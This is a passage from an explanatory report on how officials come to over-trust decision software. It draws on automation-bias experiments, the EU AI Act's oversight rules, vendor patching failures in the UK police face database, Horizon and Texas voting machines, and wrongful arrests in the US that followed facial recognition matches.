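A second official might catch an error that the first one misses. The NASA report describes a direct test of this idea, as well as tests of training and an on-screen prompt. Skitka put 144 students through four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

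Pairs and students working alone did not differ significantly in either omission or commission errors. If a person alone follows about half of the six wrong instructions, as these students did on average, two people judging independently would both be fooled only about a quarter of the time. Pairs should then have followed about one and a half fewer wrong instructions, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected that drop.

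Skitka had anticipated that pairs might do no better, because people often try less hard when they share a task. She cites a 1989 study in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to speak up in time for the pilot to act. A supervisor who signs off a colleague's decisions between other jobs works under similar conditions. The experiment did not test review by a second official who receives the claim without knowing what the first one decided.

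Training did make a difference, though only to commission errors. Skitka gave the students one of three sets of instructions.

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check every instruction, and people with such aids tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

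Explaining the two types of error to students reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Ordering students to check everything did not significantly reduce these errors on its own. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions, which made no difference. Agencies favor both of these measures, which are inexpensive and leave a record that someone gave a warning.

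Even the best-trained students followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A wrong instruction gives a student something to check, but when the aid gives no alert, she has to keep watching the gauges without a prompt, and knowing the name of the error does not tell her when to look. An agency could provide that prompt by regularly having caseworkers check a few claims that the software had passed.

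Kupfer and colleagues cite three experiments, by Manzey, Bahner and others between 2006 and 2012, in which participants training for a process-control task saw the system fail, rather than only having its errors described to them. They later relied on the system less, and in at least two of the experiments they checked it more. Benefits officials could practise on closed claims in which the payroll match had picked the wrong person. The practice should also include correct matches that look odd, so that staff do not learn to reject good advice. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, and the same question applies to one-off training.

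### What the screen shows, and when

Having officials decide before they see the output seems the surest way to prevent deference, because they have nothing yet to defer to, but they must then decide whether to change their minds. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets and members of the public decided first, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it does not show that deciding first caused this. An agency should still watch for the pattern, because an official who never changes her first decision gets no benefit from the tool.

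People seem to prefer deciding before they see the software's output. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Langer and others, in which people who studied job applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions than people who saw the ranking first. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, though. Deciding first also uses the time the software was supposed to save, so it is more practical for decisions that could leave someone without a home than for every case the software flags.

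Showing uncertainty could save time instead, by directing the official to the cases most likely to be wrong. In the example of 100 claims, opening every file takes the caseworker almost half an hour for each of the seven errors she can catch. If the software labels 30 matches as weak and six of the seven errors are among them, she could open only those files and find an error every ten minutes. But if the labels were unrelated to the errors, the 30 files would contain only about two of them. She would miss the other five, perhaps with more confidence because those matches had been labeled strong. An agency therefore needs to test the labels on cases whose correct results are known before it shows them to anyone.

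Showing more detail on the screen is not enough to make people check the output. Kupfer and colleagues gave half their participants a single suitability score for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The second group looked at the dashboard's opening page for longer (181 seconds against 106 in the first task), but they did not look significantly more at the background pages where they could have found the errors, and they did not choose better applicants.

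Ready-made answers may also weaken checking over time. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher's commentary on their own work in Tech Policy Press, reports that people relied more and more on systems that gave direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When the answers were later wrong, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The commentary describes an association, and its evidence is less detailed than the experiments above. If the pattern holds for officials, a week-long trial could make a tool look safer than it will be after a year.

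### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes several of these measures law for high-risk systems. The provider must help overseers stay aware of over-reliance, and overseers must be able to override an output or stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*).

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a person's face in camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception could remove much of the protection, because officials are most likely to use such software in these fields.

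None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems used in fields such as biometrics, migration and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026. The delay also covers law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

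Many agencies will have even longer to comply. Article 111(2) gives a grace period to systems already on the market, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists August 2030 as the deadline for those intended for public authorities. Components of certain large EU databases, including those used at borders, have until the end of that year.

Skitka's training experiment gives some support to the duty concerning awareness, but only if awareness includes learning about specific errors. Her students improved when they were taught about such errors, whereas a general instruction to verify did not significantly help. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act places this duty on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The objection is a good one. The law should require vendors to supply examples of their systems' real failures, but only the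 agency can give its staff time to practise on them.

Officials need the power to override software, as the border officers who had no way to correct a watchlist discovered, and using that power must be easy. In an experiment with 2,784 people cited by Bengio and colleagues, participants corrected fewer of the AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This supports a duty to make rejecting an output about as easy as accepting it, which the right to override does not guarantee.

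The two-person rule has weaker support. Skitka's results for pairs show that adding a second person may not help, so the rule's value depends on the two officials reviewing the case separately. An agency that shows the second official her colleague's answer, or gives her twenty seconds to confirm it, would repeat the conditions that failed. Separate review is more promising in theory, but these experiments did not test it.

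Regulators also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are hard to apply to a requirement such as effective human oversight. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended a course without learning whether they catch errors. A mandatory test of staff on closed claims with planted errors would measure that directly. The test should include claims that the software wrongly passed, because in Skitka's experiment neither the training nor a second person helped anyone notice what the aid had missed.

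## Why officials believe the vendor has tested and fixed the software

An official with enough time, good training and an easy way to reject a flag may still not open the file to check it because she thinks the vendor has already dealt with the errors. She may believe that the vendor tested the software for the kind of work she does, that it has fixed the faults people reported, or that it will take responsibility for any remaining errors. Assumed patching is a user's unverified belief that the vendor has already found and fixed a fault.

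### How each belief reduces checking

In the payroll example, the caseworker took 200 minutes to check 100 files containing seven errors, or a little under half an hour per error. If she believes the vendor tested the match thoroughly on claims like the ones she handles, or has since repaired it, she might expect only one error in the 100 files. Finding it would still take 200 minutes, and she could reasonably decide to spend the time on something else. But if she is wrong about the vendor, seven claimants lose their payments.

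An official who believes the vendor will answer for errors may still expect seven errors but think the vendor will bear the cost of them. She may also reason that a company that has to pay for its mistakes must have tested its product carefully, and so become more confident that it has few errors.

The aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues gives some evidence that beliefs about testing affect deference. Cadets changed their answers more readily when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but members of the public did not. The experiment did not cover repairs or liability.

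All three beliefs can be reasonable. The caseworker can rely on the vendor's testing if someone has run her version of the software, with her agency's settings, on claims like the ones she handles, and has told her how often it failed. She can rely on a repair if her agency has installed it and rerun the cases that used to go wrong. To know whether the vendor will take responsibility for errors, she would need to read the contract, which she has probably never seen. Even a generous contract might compensate the agency but not the claimant who missed his rent.

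### Tests of the wrong product, or in the wrong conditions

Essex Police used live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force said it would set the threshold, the similarity score a face must reach to raise an alert, at "0.6 or above" to get fair results across demographic groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of software made by NEC, whereas Essex used software from Corsight AI, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The same score may mean different things in the two products, so a threshold that is fair for NEC's software may not be fair for Corsight's.

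Essex Police (2026) also list evidence about the right product, including US government test results for Corsight's algorithm from July 2022. The supplier provided these results during procurement. They are useful, but a buyer who relies on a seller's results should ask whether there were others and whether they apply to the version it is buying.

Better evidence came later, when the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested Corsight's software and found no statistically significant differences by gender or ethnicity. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 86 per cent of white men on the watchlist and 94 per cent of Black men, with other groups in between. But when Essex Police tried the system with paid actors at the same threshold, it recognised only 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist, although it very rarely picked out the wrong person.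 An officer who knew only the NPL results would expect the system to miss about one wanted person in ten, not the roughly half it missed in the police trial.

A tester can also have the right product and still miss a fault. *Seeking the Source*, by Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, describes how American courts trusted breathalysers for decades. Many state laboratories could run samples through the machines but could not examine the software. When defence lawyers in New Jersey obtained the code for one model, it turned out to contain an error that could work against drivers.

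The machine normally measured two breaths, each in two ways. If the results differed too much, the driver gave a third breath, and all six readings should have counted. Because of a programming error, the software could then ignore a low reading from the second breath. The court thought up to 5 per cent of defendants might have given a third breath, so a laboratory could have run many ordinary tests without triggering the fault.

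### The steps from fault to repair

Even when a vendor knows about a fault, the fix still has to reach the software the official uses. The table follows the fault in the invented payroll match, which is that it ignores dates of birth.

| Step | What has to happen | How the caseworker may wrongly think the fault has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Someone tells the vendor about the bad matches | Her colleagues correct each claim by hand, and she assumes that one of them told the vendor |
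| Diagnosis | Engineers find that the rule ignores dates of birth | The vendor blames a typing error and closes the report |
| Fix | Engineers add dates of birth to the rule | The new rule works on most records but skips those with a missing date |
| Release | The vendor offers customers a new version | She reads the announcement and thinks it describes the version she uses |
| Installation | The agency installs the new version | Her managers have bought it but will not install it until next year |
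| Local configuration | Managers choose how strong a match must be to raise a flag | They lower the setting because the new version finds too few suspected frauds |
| Retest | Someone reruns old claims with known answers | The vendor tested the repair on another agency's records |
| Notice to users | The agency tells staff what has changed and what has not | She hears that the problem is solved, but old flags remain in the files |

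If each of the first six steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the fault will be gone from a given agency's system only about 53 per cent of the time. A retest and a notice do not remove the fault, but without them staff have no good way of knowing whether it is gone. An accurate notice is useful even when the repair has failed, because a caseworker who knows that the match still ignores dates of birth can check them first.

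An official may be used to a phone that updates itself overnight without anyone having to test or configure anything. If she expects the same of her agency's software, she will assume the vendor has already fixed a fault that made the news two years ago.

### Face searches on the Police National Database

UK police can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face from CCTV, a phone or social media. They make around 25,000 such searches of the Police National Database (PND) each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of possible matches that score above a threshold. Trained operators and then investigators are supposed to examine the matches and look for other evidence.

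The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with photographs of 401 people and a database of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But when the threshold was 0.8 and the person was not in the database, it wrongly returned matches far more often for some groups than for others.

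| Person in the photograph | Searches that wrongly returned a match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The false matches directly harm people in the database, rather than the unknown person in the photograph, because the software wrongly puts those people forward as suspects. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but found only 91.9 per cent of the people who really were in the database.

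The Home Office had signs of a problem long before it published these results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested the software in 2022, after an upgrade the year before. The software found seven times as many correct matches as before, but the tests also showed more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the NPL's test in winter 2023. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

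The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but lowered it again because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase. The police inspectorate found that the NPCC told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

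With the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. This is a much bigger drop than the NPL's test would suggest, since a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8 per cent of true matches there. CCTV images are probably worse than the NPL's photographs and so get lower scores, which would make the police lose more true matches. But many of the lost matches may have been false, because the PND holds about a hundred times as many faces as the test database and so more lookalikes. We cannot tell from the two percentages how many of the lost leads were useful.

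The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational threshold the software finds over 99 per cent of the people it should. The NPL measured 91.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.9, so the operational threshold is presumably below 0.9.

Outsiders learned about the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Leading police and crime commissioners, elected to oversee the police, complained through their association (APCC, 2025) that those responsible had not told the affected communities or the main interested organisations.

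A newer version of the software might have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the PND ran version 5.5, released in 2020, although Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the NPL's results came out. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. This is largely the vendor's own claim, but US government tests of other Cognitec algorithms give it some support. In those tests, the false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 per cent in 2018 to 0.5 per cent in 2024. An officer who assumed that Cognitec had kept improving its product may well have been right, but her searches still used the older version.

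The Home Office decided to replace the software instead. In December 2025 it announced that it had bought a new algorithm, which independent testers had found could work without significant differences between groups. It expected to start using the algorithm in 2026, but by late 2026 the government planned to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

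In the meantime, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users to examine every match. This remedy depended on officers checking carefully, which they would do less if they believed the software had been fixed. An officer who heard that the Home Office had acted on the findings and bought a new algorithm could easily have thought the bias was gone. So could an officer who heard that the threshold had been raised but not that it was later lowered.

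The reminders seem to have had limited reach. In a Home Office survey of 779 PND users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users responded, so the share may be different among the rest. Most forces also could not show that they had audited enough of their searches. According to NPCC figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, 12 forces had met or exceeded the audit requirement, 22 had sent incomplete information or none, and the other nine had no auditor or had one who could not get into the database.

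Like the PND, a police system in New South Wales, Australia, fell behind its vendor's software. Police there licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it before they stopped using it in 2025.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the Post Office affair, the law gave courts a reason to assume that the software worked. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. There were 90 such convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996.

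The rate therefore rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The rise was a reason to ask whether Horizon was creating false shortfalls, and an investigator could have asked this without any knowledge of software. The investigator might also have thought that the new system was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden.

Fujitsu knew about faults during the prosecutions. In *Bates v Post Office* in 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that the system did not alert sub-postmasters to them. Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, told the public inquiry in January 2024 that both the company and the Post Office had known about bugs since the system's early days.

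Individual investigators may not have known everything their organisation knew. One who knew only that Fujitsu maintained the system and repaired its faults could sincerely have mistaken a false shortfall for theft, which would be a case of assumed patching. An investigator who knew about the bugs and kept quiet would have been concealing evidence, and better training in how to check software would not have helped.

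Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone who wanted to use computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that courts presume this instead, according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed section 69 through a 1999 Act, according to LLG (2025), an association of local government lawyers, while Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* dates the repeal to 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

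A sub-postmaster could not easily find that evidence. He could see that his figures did not add up, but Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on the use of AI in criminal justice, told the government that the presumption needed to change. It pointed to the sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption and argued that software developers and the prosecution should have to prove that a system is reliable.

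The presumption has a practical purpose. The Ministry of Justice has warned that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every computer device was working. Calling an engineer to vouch for the clock on every mobile phone would be wasteful. But this argument is weaker when a computer's figures are the main evidence that a crime took place, as they were for many sub-postmasters. A court could then at least require the prosecution to find out from the vendor which faults it knew about and whether it had fixed them in the version that produced the evidence.

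The presumption still appears to be the law in England and Wales. A 2024 Act quashed the Horizon convictions, but the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on the presumption, describes it as a current principle. Mayer Brown reports that the ministry's proposals would keep the presumption in some form. Responses were due by April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry still listed the call for evidence only as closed.

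### A voting-machine vendor that checked its own software

Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest American maker of voting machines, supplied Texas election officials with a tool it had made for checking the software it installed. Counties have to confirm that their voting software is the version that a federal laboratory certified. They do this with a hash, a string of letters and numbers that an algorithm calculates from the software and that changes if anyone alters it. The ES&S tool compared the hash of the installed software with the hash of the certified version. If the hashes match, the two versions should be identical.

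Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* describes how, in 2020, Brian Mechler, an engineering scientist testing the software for the state, forgot to load the certified hash. The hash-checking tool reported a match anyway. The program that compared the hashes had produced an error message because one was missing, but a script written by ES&S still reported success. Mechler found the same fault with every ES&S machine model he tested. The tool was not used to count votes, and Zero Day does not report any tampering with the machines.

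A county official might have trusted the tool because it came with certified software. But there is no sign that the federal laboratories tested such tools, and they seem to have confirmed only that the vendor had submitted one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended in 2008 that someone test them, and found four years later that the responsible agency had no plans to do so.

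Mechler's report and state officials' emails also describe ES&S employees performing hash checks that county officials should have done themselves. The state told the company that a check by the technician who had installed the software could not keep the vendor honest. ES&S denies that its technicians completed hash checks. The company says they used another comparison to confirm they had installed the right version, and that it then encouraged customers to do their own hash check. Even if the company's account is correct, a county official could reasonably have thought the technician had already done what was necessary.

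One contract made independent checking harder because Collin County would lose its warranty unless it let ES&S employees do the acceptance testing of new equipment and software. In Texas, acceptance testing includes a hash check, although ES&S says its technicians do not do that step.

Some hash checks failed, and ES&S told county officials to ignore the failures, saying they came from a small image file that displayed a copyright date. ES&S seems to have been right. The federal laboratories examined the file and agreed that it was harmless, and the state allowed counties to use the software in the 2020 election. But county officials could not tell a harmless mismatch from a malicious one, and they were learning to dismiss mismatches even though the check had no other way to warn them.

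The counties also had a practical reason to leave the work to ES&S. A security specialist who had assessed voting machines for California told Zero Day that vendors often do these checks because officials find the process daunting. After the Texas findings, ES&S said it was simplifying the procedure. A simpler check would help, as long as the county does it and someone independent has tested the tool.

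### What vendors promise

An official who assumes that the vendor will take responsibility for errors is guessing at what the contract says. In 2015 the facial recognition company FaceFirst disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Under such a term, an agency would struggle to recover money merely because the software matched the wrong person, though it might have other grounds for a claim. The disclaimer is more than ten years old and comes from one company, so it is poor evidence of what vendors promise now, but it does show that an official cannot assume the vendor promised accuracy just because her agency paid for the software.

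Vendors may expect officials to catch errors, as the manufacturer of the facial recognition program did in the Lipps case. If an officer relies on the vendor's testing while the vendor relies on the officer's checking, each has less reason to look for errors, and a wrong match can go unnoticed.

An agency could reduce this confusion through its purchase contract, which could require the vendor to report faults that other customers find, identify the affected versions, and supply repairs within a fixed time. The contract could also specify who installs and retests repairs, and allow the agency to run its own tests without losing its warranty. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators could require contractual limits on how long an agency may use a facial recognition product. The UK government plans to make police show independent test evidence that their facial recognition does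 not discriminate. This would give officers better grounds for trusting the testing, if the evidence covers the version and threshold they use.

### Measuring what officials believe

The idea that officials skip checks because they assume the vendor has fixed the software is an inference from cases like these. The cases show that faults can persist for years after someone discovers them and that officials may have reasons to believe the faults were fixed, but they do not show that this belief led any official to skip a check. A police officer may have accepted a bad match because she was in a hurry, and a Texas county may have left the hash check to ES&S because it was difficult.

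In the survey of PND users, about a third wrongly thought that a facial recognition match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification or were unsure whether it does. This suggests that many misunderstood the evidential value of the software's output, but it does not show what they assumed about Cognitec's testing or repairs.

A more direct survey would name a known fault and ask officials whether their own version still has it, how sure they are, and how they know. Comparing the answers with the agency's installation records would show how many wrongly believed the fault had been fixed. The survey would not show whether that belief changed their work, because careless officials might also know the least about the software.

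An experiment could test whether officials check less because they believe their own software has been repaired or merely because they know a repair exists. An agency could give officials closed cases to decide, tell them about a fault in the software, and randomly assign them to three groups. It could tell the first group that the vendor had not repaired the fault, the second that the vendor had released a repair, and the third that the vendor had released a repair but the agency had not yet installed it. If the second group opened fewer files than the first, the news of a repair had reduced their checking. The third group should check as much as the first, since both know their software still has the fault. If the third group checked less, knowing that a repair existed had reassured them even though they knew it was not installed.

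## How a facial recognition result becomes a wrongful arrest

Police use facial recognition searches to identify someone in a photograph or video. If the name is wrong, an analyst, a detective, a witness and a judge may all have to accept it before an innocent person goes to jail. Any of them could stop the case, but some of their checks only repeat the software's mistake.

### From an image to a warrant

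The search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that might come from CCTV, a phone or a video doorbell. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that the software finds the face, converts its features into a numerical template and compares this with the templates in a database. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the software discards scores below a threshold.

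A blurred or partly hidden face shows fewer distinguishing features, so a stranger may score about as well as the right person. Auditors found that UK users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, according to a Guardian story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

The software returns a ranked list of candidates. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026) says that somebody always ranks first, even if the culprit isn't in the database. However, a high match threshold can leave the list empty. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

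An analyst compares the probe image with the candidates and chooses one or none. She can reject obvious mistakes, such as a man thirty years too old. But the software has already removed most of the faces that look different from the probe, leaving her with the ones that are hardest to tell apart.

The detective receives a name and perhaps a score. If he thinks he has found the culprit, he may put that person's photograph in a line-up. If a witness picks it, the detective can apply for a warrant, and the judge will rely largely on what he writes in the application. The officers who make the arrest, perhaps in another state, may see only the warrant, so they may not know how poor the original image was or who the software ranked second.

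### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025 a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. According to the police report described in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, investigators used facial recognition to compare surveillance footage with a photograph of Jalil Richardson. His wife says officers told her that he was an "85% match" and that this was why they had charged him. The buyer and his brother, who had also been at the sale, picked Richardson out of a photo line-up at separate times.

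Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away. He learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about an unrelated disturbance and they arrested him. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after his attorney produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina when the seller handed over the car. Richardson says the arrest cost him his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

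The sheriff's office disputes that the case was a misidentification by AI. In a statement printed in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, it says the software only suggested a possible suspect. Both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, detectives had "other information", and a judge later found probable cause for the arrest. The State Attorney's Office said the 85 per cent match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause.

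This is a serious defence, because a conscientious detective might well think that two people who had each spent half an hour with the seller could recognise him. But they saw Richardson's photograph only because software had picked him for his resemblance to the man in the footage.

### What the two witnesses added

A photo line-up mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of "fillers", people the police know are innocent. In a complaint about another Florida arrest, quoted by Reason, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects that police choose fillers who resemble the suspect, not the culprit. If the software picked an innocent man because he resembles the culprit, and the police then chose fillers because they resemble him, an honest witness will tend to think he looks the most like the culprit.

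The invented figures in the table illustrate how much this matters when a detective initially thinks the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

| | Suspect found through an unrelated tip | Suspect found by a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a witness picks him if he is guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a witness picks him if he is innocent | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that he is guilty once one witness picks him | 92% | 60% |
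| Chance that he is guilty once two witnesses pick him | 99% | 69% |

Two identifications make an ordinary suspect's guilt nearly certain, but if the suspect is a lookalike, there is still almost a one in three chance that he is innocent. If the detective had initially put the chance of guilt at one in ten, which may be more realistic after a search with a poor image, two identifications of a lookalike would raise it only to one in five.

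The brothers were shown the line-ups at separate times so that neither could influence the other, but they could still make the same mistake for the same reason. They had spent half an hour with the seller, which should have made them better at telling him from a lookalike, so the 40 per cent in the table may be too high for them. Both nevertheless picked a man who had been at work in another state.

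Police could make the line-up fairer by choosing fillers who look as much like the person in the footage as the suspect does. If all six faces resembled the culprit equally, a witness who had to guess would pick an innocent suspect only one time in six. Even then, the line-up would test only whether the suspect looks like the culprit, which the software had already reported.

### What an 85 per cent score means

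The similarity score measures only how alike two images are. The sheriff's office called it "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", which a detective could easily take to mean an 85 per cent chance that Richardson was the seller. To work out the chance that the images show the same person, the detective would also have to know how often strangers score that high, how many faces the software searched, and how likely it was that the culprit's face was among them.

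A high match score is weaker evidence when the database is larger. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has access to a system run by the sheriff of Pinellas County, with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs. Suppose one stranger's photograph in a million would score 85 or more against a particular probe image. A search of all 40 million would find about 40 strangers. If the culprit was in the database and also scored 85, he would be one of about 41 candidates, and if he was not in it, every candidate would be innocent. A search of only 1,000 faces would hardly ever find a stranger who scored that high, so a score of 85 would be strong evidence.

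The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and Richardson's photograph may have come from somewhere else, but the example shows why a detective cannot judge how sure to be from a percentage alone. The sheriff's office says that image quality and the angle of the face can alter the score. Scores from different products may not be comparable either, which was the problem with the Essex Police threshold. In the other Florida case, the software gave a score of 93 per cent to a man whom prosecutors also eventually cleared.

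### Wrong alerts in Western Australia

A live facial recognition system, like the one in Essex, alerts officers when a passer-by seems to be on a watchlist. The Western Australia Police Force trialled one from June to October 2026. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives figures from partway through the trial, and the force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures.

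| | Partway through | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 905,000 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police published the share of scanned faces that set off a wrong alert, which is a commuter's risk of being wrongly flagged when she walks past the camera. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, because that is his risk of stopping the wrong person. The interim figure for that share was about one in 26, more than 4,000 times the commuter's risk. The gap is so large because hardly any passers-by were on the watchlist, so nearly all the scans produced no alert.

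The share of alerts that are wrong would change with the crowd even if the software stayed the same. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. If wrong alerts occurred there at the average rate for the trial, one or two of the 15 were wrong, or about one in ten. If nobody in the crowd were on the watchlist, every alert would be wrong.

London's Metropolitan Police had better results. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so about one in 200 was wrong. The difference from Perth could come from the software, the threshold, the watchlist or the number of wanted people who walked past.

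None of these rates applies to a search like the one in Jacksonville. When police use a watchlist, they already know who they are looking for and why, so an officer can often settle whether a match is right within minutes by asking the man he has stopped for identification. In Jacksonville, checking Richardson's identification would only have confirmed his name. The detective needed evidence about the crime to connect him to the stolen car. A mistake in this kind of search can also take far longer to come to light, as it did for Richardson.

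### Robert Dillon, Angela Lipps and a correct match

The other Florida case began in November 2023, when a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Facial recognition software flagged Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Police arrested him in August 2024 and held him overnight, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

In June 2026 Dillon sued the city and several officers. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes his complaint, which alleges that the lead investigator treated Dillon's place on a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification and omitted evidence in his favour from the warrant application. If the investigator did omit that evidence, the judge could not have weighed it. The complaint also says that the investigator ignored a report that the suspect was a regular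 customer, although Dillon had never been to Jacksonville Beach. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment on pending litigation, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database and is also a defendant, responded that facial recognition results are never "matches" and that police must investigate independently. It called failure to do so "a people problem". The manufacturer in Angela Lipps's case also left the checking to the police.

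Lipps, the Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, also appears to have sued. CaraComp reported in November 2026 that an unnamed Tennessee woman was seeking $10 million from the police in Fargo, North Dakota, over an arrest that followed a false match. Another agency supplied the match, and a detective used it to get a nationwide warrant. The police deny that they broke any law, though they could still admit that the match was wrong. The charges against Lipps were dismissed, but the legality of her arrest is still in dispute.

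Another case in Jacksonville shows that even a correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Biometric Update, citing a local report, describes a sex offender who sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The sheriff's office searched for the face, apparently found the man it belonged to, and arrested him. He was a supermarket assistant manager with two children, and after he posted bail a court ordered him to live apart from them. The software seems to have identified the face correctly, but the police had no good reason to think that the man in the photographs had sent them.

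### What police inspectors found in Britain

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition* in November 2026. "Retrospective" means searching for a face after the event. In its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS calls the technology valuable when police use it appropriately but warns that they must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

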